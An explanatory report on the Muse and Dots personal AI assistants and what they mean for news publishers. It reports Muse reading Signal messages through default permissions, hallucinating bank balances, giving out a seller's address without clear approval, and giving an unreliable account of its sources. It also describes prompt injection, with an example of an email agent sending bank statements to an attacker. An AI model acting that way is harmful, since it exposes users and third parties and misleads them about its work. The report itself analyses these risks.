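# Muse and Dots: the Meta and OpenAI personal assistants and what they mean for news publishers

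## What are Muse and Dots, and when did they launch?

Muse and Dots are AI personal assistants that carry out tasks for their users. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes Muse. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes Dots. Both came out in September 2026 and reached the UK roughly ten weeks later. People message them much as they would text a friend, and can ask them for the news, among other things.

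The newer kind of assistant can act as well as answer questions, and it can start without a prompt. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a post of 2 December 2026, describes a user whose television, bought a few weeks ago, is now on sale for $300 less. The assistant finds the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A chatbot could only have explained how price matching works, and the user would have had to notice the sale, think to ask about it and make the claim.

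The industry calls such software an AI agent. It uses a language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's answers, to take actions such as opening websites, filling in forms and sending email, as well as to answer questions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported for the Associated Press that technology companies are promoting agents as the next step after chatbots. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests picturing Muse as a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information on command. This is nearly literal, since each user's assistant has its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre). Meta calls Muse an agent, while OpenAI has used both "agent" and the plainer word "assistant" for Dots.

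A publisher is an organisation that pays for and publishes journalism. A briefing is a news summary that the assistant writes and sends to the user as a message, on request or on a schedule. The assistant writes it from reporting that somebody else paid for, which is why the trade title Press Gazette has argued that these products extract value from journalism.

### The launches in order

In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay promising everyone a capable personal agent that would work around the clock. Meta launched Muse the next month, on Tuesday 8 September, in the United States only. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), is dated 8 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) also places the announcement on that Tuesday. Some accounts give 9 September, probably because of next-day coverage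 such as Albergotti's article, which appeared on the 9th but also places the announcement on Tuesday.

Three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI presented Dots at DevDay, its conference for software developers in San Francisco. In *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, Fried (2026) called it an answer to Meta's product. The first release was gradual and extended beyond the US. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI opened Dots to eligible customers in "supported markets" but excluded subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its more expensive plan for individuals, in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

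Meta meanwhile launched Muse in Canada in September and in Mexico, Singapore and Japan by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). Australia followed in mid-November. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse launched in the UK on 24 November, after the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, had worked with Meta on the product's terms and conditions.

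OpenAI launched Dots in the UK on Wednesday 2 December 2026, eight days after Muse arrived there on 24 November. Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the rollout was happening "today", and OpenAI's own announcement of the UK expansion carries the same date. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026), published on Thursday 3 December, says only that OpenAI brought Dots to the UK "on Wednesday", shortly after Muse, which a reader could take to mean 25 November.

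Americans had been using Muse for eleven weeks, and Dots had been out for nine, when the assistants reached the UK. So some of the evidence about how they behave, and some of the complaints about them, date from before then.

In the EU, however, Dots launched before Muse. OpenAI's 2 December release covered the whole European Economic Area, and *Meet Muse* (2026), Meta's post announcing the EU launch, is dated 7 December 2026.

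### Who can use them, where and at what price

Muse is for people aged 18 and over, and most users pay nothing. At the US launch, Meta offered it as an app for iPhone and Android, on the web, and through direct messages in WhatsApp (Meta, 2026). Meta also promised a version for its AI glasses. In the first week of December, it began selling the Muse Charm in the United States, a $299 device for talking to the assistant without a phone or computer.

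Heavy users of Muse can buy a subscription. In the US, $20 a month buys 500 million tokens a week and $100 a month buys 3 billion a week, according to a TechCrunch report of 12 November cited in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026). AI companies measure use in tokens, which are fragments of text. Muse will also phone US businesses for subscribers, but not for free users.

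Dots too is for adults, and it requires a paid ChatGPT plan. For the first nine weeks, OpenAI offered it only on expensive plans. It was available to Pro subscribers and to companies on the Business Premium plan, while large organisations on the Enterprise plan got a trial version that was off by default. The Pro plan has three tiers, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, and OpenAI lists the upper two at $200 and $500 a month.

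On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots worldwide to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*). The cheapest plan with Dots now costs the same as the cheapest paid version of Muse. OpenAI also added Dots to the Business Standard plan and turned it on by default for Enterprise customers. ChatGPT's Free and Go plans are not included.

The two assistants started out in different kinds of messaging service, which suggests that Meta had personal use in mind and OpenAI had office work in mind. Muse was available in WhatsApp, where people talk to family and friends. A user had to create a dot (OpenAI's word for one user's assistant, which appears as a fuzzy coloured character) on a desktop computer, and could then reach it through ChatGPT or through two workplace chat services, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer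 to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, counted more than 4,000 apps that a dot could connect to at launch.

On launch day, Capelouto (2026) wrote in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that ordinary texting would come soon. On 28 October, OpenAI began a test release for Pro users in the United States, who can text their dot through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, or RCS, the newer standard for texts on Android phones. The dot also texts users unprompted with updates it judges relevant to them, and a news briefing would fit well among these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for November (2026) record no extension of texting to other plans or countries, so British users who got Dots in December may not have it. The same notes record that the dot got its own tab in ChatGPT's mobile app from 19 November, again for Pro users first and not in the UK.

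### How many people use them

The most widely repeated figures for Muse are 10 million downloads and 2.1 million daily users by early October, and 5.2 million daily users by the end of November. The Media Leader reports all three second-hand, and its date for the downloads is too early. According to the TechCrunch report it links to, published on 20 October, Muse reached 10 million US downloads in 40 days. Counting from 8 September, that would be 18 October.

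Daily users are a better guide than downloads to how many people might see a morning briefing, because downloads include people who tried the app once and forgot about it. The number of daily users more than doubled in about two months. It is unclear how much of that growth came from new countries, because Meta was adding them throughout the period and The Media Leader does not break down the total. The Media Leader also reports that nobody yet knows how many people in the UK use Muse.

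Ingham reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, but did not say how often someone must open the app to count as a user. Zuckerberg called it one of Meta's most successful launches ever. Eleven million is a large number for a new app but small compared with the billions of people who use Meta's other services, and it does not show how many people use Muse for news. The only information on what people do with Muse is Meta's statement that a quarter of North American users cited shopping, the most popular use.

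There seems to be no comparable figure for Dots; neither The Media Leader nor OpenAI's release notes include one. Its audience was probably much smaller than Muse's until December because of the subscription price, and Fried described the first customers as high-end subscribers, mostly developers. The move to the $20 plan could change that quickly.

### How each company earns money from its assistant

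Zuckerberg has said that commissions on what people buy will fund Muse, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer. Subscriptions from heavy users will add to that revenue. The plan helps explain the UK launch, for which Meta signed up retailers including Marks & Spencer, Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail and ASOS. Users can connect their personal accounts with some of these retailers so that Muse can reorder their usual groceries.

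A news briefing earns Meta no commission, because nobody buys anything when they read one. It presumably helps the company by bringing people back to the assistant every morning, and after reading the headlines they may go on to order groceries.

Meta has promised that Muse does not share a person's conversations, or the data in that person's virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, summarized this as a promise to keep conversations away from advertising. The promise only restricts where the data can go, so Meta could still show ads inside Muse later, as long as it does not choose them by reading the conversations.

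OpenAI makes money from Dots through subscriptions. For the first month, it did not count a dot's work against the usage allowance in a customer's plan, and it said terms for each plan would follow. Dots gained shopping later than Muse did. On 13 November, OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States. Wallet lets a dot pay for goods once the user has approved the shop, the items and the total with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI's note introducing Wallet does not mention a commission.

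Subscriptions may not remain Dots' only source of income. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at DevDay that they should expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. Most of those people would not pay $20 a month, so a product on that scale would need another source of income. OpenAI already sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its help centre has a section on setting up and managing campaigns. Its release notes on Dots, from the launch in September to the end of November, do not mention advertising.

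## How do the assistants act for a user, and what has gone wrong?

Suppose a user in Boston asks Muse to book a train to New York on Friday, leaving after the day's last meeting and costing less than $100. Muse has to check when the meeting ends, find a suitable train, buy the ticket and send it to the user. To do that, it needs access to the user's calendar and a way to spend the user's money.

### From request to ticket

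The language model, which in Muse's case is Meta's Muse Spark, first breaks the request into steps. It then writes one action, such as opening a page or typing a date into a box. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, as text or as a picture of the screen, to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. An agent is mostly this loop repeated many times. If the five o'clock train has sold out, the returned page shows that, and the model tries the six o'clock.

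The loop runs on the user's virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and browser, not on the phone. One physical server can run many virtual machines, and a program inside one should not be able to read the files in another. Without this separation, a single fault could expose everybody's email. Meta keeps the assistant, the user's data and the logins for connected services together on the user's virtual machine, and promises that no other user's agent can reach it.

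Muse finds out when the meeting ends by reading the calendar through a connector, a link the user sets up between the assistant and another service. The user also decides what each connector allows, and can, for example, let Muse read email but not send it. SiliconANGLE mentions email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart home accounts as useful connections, and points out that these cover far more than Facebook and Instagram can access.

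If the railway has no connector, the assistant opens the company's website in its own browser and fills in the booking form as a person would. This works on many more sites, but it fails more easily, because a redesigned form can cause the model to make errors and a site can block automated visitors.

Muse also keeps what it learns about the user. Meta says it can act on details that a person mentioned only once, so someone who once mentioned disliking the noisy end of the train might get a seat in the quiet car without asking. Muse can also keep working after the user closes the app. If no ticket under $100 is on sale yet, it can keep checking and send a message when one appears.

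The payment, like everything else Muse sends to the internet, needs approval from a second program, which Meta calls Sentinel. Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it. According to Constantin, it treats permission to read and permission to change things separately, with time limits on both. It lets low-risk tasks through and asks the user before anything consequential, so Muse could look up the timetable without asking, but the user would have to approve the ticket purchase on their phone. Once the user agrees, Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, which hides the real card number by creating one that works only once. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, which the user can read.

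A dot would book the train in much the same way. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements and meetings among the tasks OpenAI intends dots to handle. Each dot has its own computer and browser in a data centre. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), the user can look inside that computer and can also give the dot access to a laptop. OpenAI gives the example of an early tester whose dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

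### Where the two products differ

Most of the details about Dots below come from Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security guide dated 3 December that quotes OpenAI's help pages. The details about Muse are those Meta gave when it launched the assistant.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Muse Spark | GPT-6 Astra at launch |
| Memory | The user can tell Muse to forget specific things | The dot shares memories with ChatGPT; the user cannot view or delete single dot memories |
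| Approval | Muse asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something | The dot should ask before a payment or booking, and can also ask before opening each new website |
| Passwords | Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them | The model does not see passwords from 1Password or from ChatGPT's sign-in form |
| Payment | Link, with a single-use card number | ChatGPT Wallet, at first for Pro subscribers in the US |
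| Training | The user can opt out | The user can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |

Muse looks clearly better than Dots on memory, at least on paper. A user who regrets telling Muse about an illness can ask it to forget, while a Dots user cannot check what the dot has kept. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing information, but the dot keeps what it already has. Meta's announcement does not specify whether Muse only stops using a forgotten fact or Meta also erases it from storage, a difference that matters to anyone worried about privacy.

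The approvals also cover less than a user might assume. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with saved logins once the user agrees. It then stays signed in until the session expires, so approving a login on Monday may also let the dot back into the account on Wednesday. The dot should still ask before paying, and OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. The password protection does not cover passwords that the user pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

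OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", which let users set preferences for what a dot may do, and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. The check seems to do a similar job to Sentinel. OpenAI has also restricted the research a dot does without being asked. TechSpot reports that this research uses read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. This limit seems sensible, because nobody is watching when a dot starts work unprompted.

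Meta and OpenAI both let users keep their conversations out of model training, but the user has to find the setting. The Dots setting also controls whether OpenAI can train on the actions a dot takes and on data from connected apps, which for many people will include email.

### Messages that Muse should not have had

The most detailed account of Muse's failures comes from Meta employees. For the Reuters article *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which employees described "undesired actions" by Muse. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report faults to the team that builds Muse.

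One employee used Muse on her personal phone, and it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. She wrote that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission to read push notifications by default on Android.

Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to try to reproduce this. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility settings, which help people with disabilities use their computers. In both cases, Muse relied on permissions from the initial set-up rather than on a connector.

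On the two devices above, Muse could read Signal messages without breaking Signal's encryption. A message has to be decrypted on the recipient's phone before anyone can read it. Notifications often display the full message, and software with permission to read notifications can read it there. The tests still show a weakness in Meta's assurance that people choose which apps Muse connects to, because a user who doesn't see Signal in the list of connectors could reasonably conclude that Muse cannot read Signal messages.

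Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the Reuters examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That is hard to reconcile with the colleague's account of a permission that was on by default. Even if every user tapped "allow" during set-up, few would have understood that this let Muse read their private messages. Apple seems to have thought the controls were too loose. It changed its operating system that week to give people more control over agents' use of data, after a columnist for *Inc.* magazine accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

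In the other, stranger group of posts, Muse messaged some employees about product orders that were not theirs, offered unrequested career advice and brought up a childcare request the recipient had never made. One man used Muse to check the weather and tides for his fishing trips. In early November, its usual update also included bank balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the balances belonged to someone else.

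Muse may have invented the balances, as language models sometimes invent facts (known as hallucination). Or data from one account may have reached another, which would mean that the separation between virtual machines, or something connected to them, had failed. Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right.

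Balances given to the exact cent are only weak evidence of a real account, since a model can invent a precise figure as easily as a round one. Meta could search its records for an account with those balances, but outsiders cannot. The model probably invented them, since models often make things up and Meta designed the system specifically to prevent leaks. Still, Roberts said "many" of the messages, not all of them. Invention would also be a problem for anyone relying on Muse for information, because it would mean that Muse put false balances in the same friendly update as real tide information.

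### Actions the user did not expect

Some of the problems arose when Muse did roughly what its user had asked. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Matt Robb let Muse handle something he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a collection, but Robb did not realise that anyone was coming.

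TechSpot states that Muse gave out the address without permission. Sood reports that Meta was still investigating and that Muse may have been acting on an authorisation Robb had already given. Sood's more cautious account is better supported, but not very reassuring. "Sell this for me" could reasonably include telling the buyer where to collect the item, but most sellers would still want to know before a stranger came to their door. An approval system that doesn't alert them before then either requests approval for the wrong thing or requests it too early.

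Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* that contractors had quietly placed some of the phone calls people made through Muse. Employees objected on privacy grounds. A user who gives software a medical detail to book an appointment has not necessarily agreed to tell a contractor. TechSpot also reports that one contractor made a racist remark during a call, and describes the calls as an internal experiment that Meta has since rolled back.

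Muse sometimes fails to do the job. A BBC reporter who tried it for a week spent an hour without success on Amazon, which blocks Muse. Amazon complains that Muse did not identify itself properly, an argument that also matters to publishers.

Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, says he was slow to warm to AI but still found Muse "actually pretty good". His review for the phone website Android Authority recommends that people new to AI start with Muse, partly because it greets them with a mascot instead of an empty page. His experience may well be more typical than Robb's. A couple of dozen posts from a group for reporting faults show what kinds of mistake are possible, but not how often they happen among millions of users. In a statement at the launch, quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital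 rights group, warned that agents could damage someone's reputation, leak medical information or empty a bank account with little input from the user.

All of these incidents involve Muse, but this does not show that Dots is safer, because Muse came out three weeks earlier, is free and has been through Reuters' tests. The day before OpenAI presented Dots, it postponed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns about its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised actions. A persistent assistant can help a user by looking for another train when the first is full, but it may also do things that the user never gave it permission to do.

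Zuckerberg has cited Muse's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have good reasons to make safe products, because they want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal trouble. Muse's terms of service weaken the second reason because, as Paul reports, they make users responsible for what the agent does.

### Prompt injection

Nobody in the stories so far was trying to make the assistant misbehave. Prompt injection is a deliberate attempt to do so by putting instructions in material the assistant will read. It can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the web page opened to carry it out as text. If the page contains a sentence that looks like an order, the model may follow it.

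OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that has access to a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing misleading text. The agent reads it while doing an ordinary task, then finds bank statements and sends them to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need the user's password because the agent already has access to the account.

The risk grows with the amount of outside material that an assistant reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Dots launched on a newer model, so the rates may no longer apply. The pattern is still worrying because an assistant spends much of its time on outside content, and even a morning briefing involves reading pages that strangers wrote.

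OpenAI trains its models to resist such instructions and adds other protections, including the approvals described above. OpenAI says in its help pages that these defences reduce the risk of an unwanted action but "do not eliminate it". Xcelcor advises starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

Meta puts more weight on limiting the damage. Even if a web page misleads Muse, Sentinel still controls what leaves the virtual machine, and Muse cannot reveal a password it has never seen. Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, says the design also helps keep trusted data away from the internet. The approach is sound because it does not require the model to recognise every trick, but it still relies on Sentinel detecting the harmful action or the user reading the approval request before tapping yes. Mathrubhumi, an Indian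 news outlet, reports that pre-launch tests found Muse vulnerable to prompt injection, and that attacks occasionally got past its guardrails.

### Privacy promises, and the people they leave out

Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems. Constantin points out that this promise is currently a policy, not a technical restriction, so Meta could change it without rebuilding anything.

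A planned version called Muse Confidential VM would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents even if it wanted to. At the September launch, Meta promised this version for later in 2026. This encryption would not have prevented the Signal reminder, because Muse would still have to read the user's data to work, and the employee's complaint was about what Muse had read.

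Another problem is that only the user controls the settings, while much of the information in an inbox or a calendar is about other people. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse could build up a memory of its users' friends, family and contacts. Meta apparently saw no problem with the example in its launch announcement, in which Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations. What people eat can reveal their religion or an illness. The friends may never have opened Muse, and they have no setting to change. The employee's sister had none either, even though she had chosen an encrypted service.

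This is a professional problem for journalists as well as a personal one, because sources often contact them through Signal. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains reporters in digital security, cautions in *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* that agents may behave unexpectedly once they have access to considerable personal data. A reporter who installs Muse on an Android phone could expose a confidential source's messages through notifications, as happened with the sister's messages, and the source would have no way of knowing. To prevent this, besides checking the list of connectors, the reporter would have to turn off Muse's access to notifications in the phone's settings or keep Muse off that phone.

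## How is a news briefing made and delivered in a chat?

A user might tell the assistant, "Send me five news stories every morning at 7:30." Each day, the assistant then has to start work without another prompt, find the news, choose five stories, summarise them and send the result. OpenAI has documented the scheduling in some detail. The two companies have explained much less about the other steps, though a good deal can be inferred from how agents work.

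### From the request to the message

A language model runs only when it receives input, so other software has to store the user's request and start the model at the right time. ChatGPT does this with a feature called scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can later edit, pause or delete a task, and the suggested examples include a daily brief. Exact delivery times require a paid plan, which every Dots user has, while free users can only choose a broad period such as the morning. The page does not mention dots, so a dot's schedule may work a little differently.

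Meta's launch announcement does not describe a fixed schedule. But Muse can evidently repeat a job, because the man who received the unexplained bank balances was getting a regular update on weather and tides.

At the set time, the scheduler gives the model the saved instruction, much as if the user had just typed it, probably along with some of what the assistant remembers about the user. The user may not be there to answer questions, and a ChatGPT task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending a message to someone else. Searching and reading would not normally need approval, but a user who has told a dot to ask before opening each new website might find a permission request instead of a briefing.

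The model then writes search queries, perhaps "UK news this morning" and a few on subjects the user follows. A search typically returns headlines, links and short extracts. The model can open the articles or write from the extracts alone, which is quicker but riskier because an extract may omit a detail that changes the story's meaning.

The model chooses its five stories from results the search engine has already selected, so a report missing from those results has little chance of reaching the briefing, however good it is. The model picks and orders the stories using the instruction and the information it has about the user.

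OpenAI has explained how topics are chosen most fully for Pulse, a daily-update feature it has since retired. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists saved memories, thumbs up or down on earlier items, direct requests and connected apps as influences. It also lists "News & trends", which included subjects close to those the user had already explored. There seems to be no such list for Dots, but a dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes that memory as a way for ChatGPT to learn a user's preferences and projects. For Muse, Meta gives the example of a grocery list made from a recipe the user saved on Instagram, which suggests that activity on Meta's other services could also affect the choice of news.

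The assistant might move an interest-rate decision to the top of the briefing if the user has been asking about mortgages. A famine that leads most front pages might drop to sixth place, which would leave it out of a five-story briefing. A newspaper editor also ranks stories, but does so once for all readers, who can compare one front page with another. The assistant ranks them separately for each user, who does not see the stories it left out.

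The model then writes a few sentences on each story, often combining reports from several outlets. It can introduce errors at this step, and even when every fact is right, it may be hard to tell which outlet found it. When the briefing is ready, ChatGPT can send the user a phone notification or an email. A Muse user could read the briefing in the Muse app or in WhatsApp, and the app also has an "Ideas" tab for unprompted suggestions, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026).

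### Five routes from the newsroom to the assistant

The search in this example is only one way for reporting to reach an assistant, and a single briefing could use several.

Programs called crawlers build a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages, by copying pages in bulk. Much of that copying is done by 7:30, so the assistant only has to look things up. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's monitoring tasks, which watch for changes on a user's behalf, can search the web.

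A user-triggered fetch is when the assistant opens a page because a user's task calls for it. Muse and Dots can do this with their own browsers. To a publisher's server, the visit can look different from a crawler's or a person's. ChatGPT agent, a forerunner of Dots, signed each request it sent to a website, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

If the user subscribes to a newspaper, the assistant may be able to log in and read its paywalled articles. Neither Meta's launch announcement nor OpenAI's page on scheduled tasks mentions newspaper subscriptions, but both assistants can sign in to websites, and a newspaper's login form works much like a shop's.

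The fourth route is email. Many publishers send newsletters, which an assistant can read if it has permission to read the user's email. On ChatGPT's Plus plan and above, a user can also create a task that starts when a message from a particular sender arrives in Gmail. A subscriber could have ChatGPT summarise a newspaper's morning email as soon as it arrives, and never open the email.

The fifth route is a feed under a licensing deal, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its content. The publisher can then supply articles directly as data, so the assistant doesn't need to find them on the open web. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, reports that the Guardian has such a deal and that the BBC has tried to block AI companies.

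The table shows what the companies have documented about each route. The Muse entries come from Meta's launch announcement. The Dots entries combine OpenAI's ChatGPT documentation with the details of Dots given earlier.

| Route | Muse | Dots | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | No mention | ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can search the web | Whose index the assistant uses for news, and how it ranks outlets |
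| User-triggered fetch | Documented: Muse has its own browser | Documented: each dot has its own browser | How often the assistant opens the article itself |
| Subscriber login | Documented for websites in general | Documented for websites in general | Whether a briefing can include text from behind a paywall, and how much |
| Newsletters in the inbox | Documented for email in general | Documented for email in general | Whether a briefing uses newsletters when the user has not asked for them |
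| Licensed feed | No mention | OpenAI has licensing deals, but their use in Dots is not documented | Whether licensed reporting gets priority in a briefing |

The finished message may not show how the assistant got the news. The same two sentences about a court case could come from a free web page, an article the user's subscription paid for, or a feed OpenAI paid for. This matters to the publisher, which is paid differently in each case.

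### From answering questions to starting the conversation

AI companies were offering briefings before Muse and Dots existed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) suggested asking the agent to look at a calendar and give a briefing on upcoming client meetings "based on recent news". The news was used to prepare for the meetings, and the user still had to ask for the briefing.

On 25 September 2025, OpenAI announced Pulse, a feature that let ChatGPT "start the conversation", at first only for Pro subscribers using the mobile app (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). OpenAI argued that a chatbot that waits for questions is limited by what people know to ask. Pulse therefore did research overnight, using the user's past chats and feedback, and presented the results in the morning as illustrated cards. The user could skim the cards, open one for more detail or ask a follow-up question.

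Pulse was more like a newspaper than most chatbots are. It came out once a day and ended with a card that read "That's all for today" and suggested subjects for the next morning. Users could tap "curate" to request something specific, and had until 10pm to do so for the next day's edition. OpenAI deleted each card after a day unless the user saved it or asked about it.

OpenAI's own examples contained little journalism and were mostly travel tips, dinner ideas and training plans. The closest to a news request was one for updates on professional tennis. Pulse sends things unasked, but many of the students who tested it started to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see, so OpenAI added more ways to do that.

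Huxe, an audio app, took a similar approach. *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in May 2026, describes Pulse and Huxe as tools that generate personalised news briefings from stored information about people, including their calendars and emails. It also cites a Reuters Institute report in which more than 75 per cent of news executives expected such apps to have a large or very large effect on publishers.

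OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, giving Pro users two more weeks with it, and advised people who liked it to schedule a daily briefing instead. This was a partial retreat, because Pulse chose subjects with or without instructions, while a user has to request a scheduled task at least once. Engadget's writer had never thought to ask ChatGPT to do something later and suspected that many other people hadn't either.

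Dots brought back unprompted messages, so a dot can text its user even if no one has set up a task. OpenAI has also begun creating some recurring updates itself. When a user connects a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature, ChatGPT may create a weekly summary that the user didn't request and has to turn off if they don't want it. OpenAI could presumably do the same with a morning news briefing.

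An assistant that sends a news briefing can reach people who would never have asked for one. This could matter a great deal to publishers because people seldom ask chatbots for news. Kunova (2026), in *What AI agents need from journalism*, reports that fewer than 4 per cent of ChatGPT queries concern current events. At roughly 2.5 billion queries a day, that is still up to 100 million. The assistant also takes over the decision to get the news, which readers used to make themselves by opening an app or typing a question.

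Publishers' work already turns up in answers to questions that aren't about news. Kunova cites an analysis by the web-traffic company Similarweb, which found that news publishers account for about a third of the citations in AI answers. Someone thinking of moving house may ask about an area and get an answer based partly on local reporting. An assistant might use the same reporting in a message about a user's weekend plans or commute, and the user might not think of it as news.

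### What a briefing looks like

There seems to be no published test of a news briefing from Muse or Dots, so the usual length of a briefing and its treatment of sources are uncertain. The nearest evidence for Muse is a shopping request described in *AI shopping assistants are cutting reviewers out of the sale* (Pachal, 2026). Pachal asked Muse to choose a robot vacuum, and the answer was surprisingly short. It named a couple of models, each with a link that let him visit a retailer or buy without leaving the app.

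Muse did not name the review sites it had used until Pachal pressed it. It had relied most on Vacuum Wars, which does extensive hands-on testing, but had also used an AI-generated list on an aromatherapy blog. Its sources did not include the well-known reviewers Wirecutter, PCMag and Consumer Reports. Pachal suspects this is because they restrict AI companies, but he points out that Muse never reported being blocked and that its account of its own research may be wrong.

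This was a single test of a shopping question, and Muse might credit its sources better in a news briefing, where the natural link is to the article rather than to a shop. Still, the test shows that Muse can base an answer on other people's work without naming them. A user who wants sources in a briefing should probably ask for them in the original instruction, such as "five stories, with the newspaper's name and a link for each".

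The follow-up questions may also lead away from the article. Meta's promotional graphic, which Constantin reproduces, includes the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" An assistant delivering news in the same style might tell a user that a rail strike starts on Friday and offer to change their ticket to New York. That would be useful, perhaps more so than the article, and the user would have little reason to read it.

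Other products show that an AI-written briefing can give its sources more prominence. Kagi News sends one briefing a day, built from thousands of RSS feeds, the lists of new articles that websites publish for software to read. The University of Michigan's *Tech Tip* (2025) recommends it partly because readers can easily reach the original sources. Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets for reliability, is launching a chatbot with prominent links and a plan to share revenue with the publishers it cites. Meta and OpenAI could also make links prominent, whether or not they pay publishers.

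### What the message leaves out

One of the five stories might be a local newspaper's report on a hospital closure. The newspaper's site shows it with the paper's name, the reporter's name and a photograph of the building. The page may also have advertisements, an offer of a cheap first month's subscription and links to last year's reports on the hospital's finances. The assistant's version might be three sentences between a football result and an interest-rate decision.

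The most obvious loss for publishers is their brand, because the assistant delivers the news in its own voice even if it names the newspaper. Axios reports that Muse users can name their agent, create its avatar and customise how it communicates. A report on a hospital closure could therefore arrive in a cheerful tone from a character called Jones, the name Pachal gave his Muse. People who get the news this way for months may come to trust the assistant without learning which newspaper covers their town.

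CJR describes one possible remedy, a format called Skill.md. Publishers could use it to tell AI agents how to preserve a publication's tone, attribute quotes and include citations. The instructions help only if AI companies build their products to follow them.

Newspapers also use layout to show how important a story is, giving one the whole front page and another a single paragraph. In a chat, five summaries of similar length look equally important, apart from their order. Publishers usually label opinion columns and design them differently from news stories, but a summary can easily lose both the label and the design.

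The summary also leaves out the publisher's advertisements and subscription offers, which the publisher can show only if the user taps a link to the source. Some readers will be glad to miss them, and a page crowded with pop-ups gives people little reason to visit. But newspapers use subscription offers to turn occasional readers into paying ones, and they cannot make those offers inside another company's chat.

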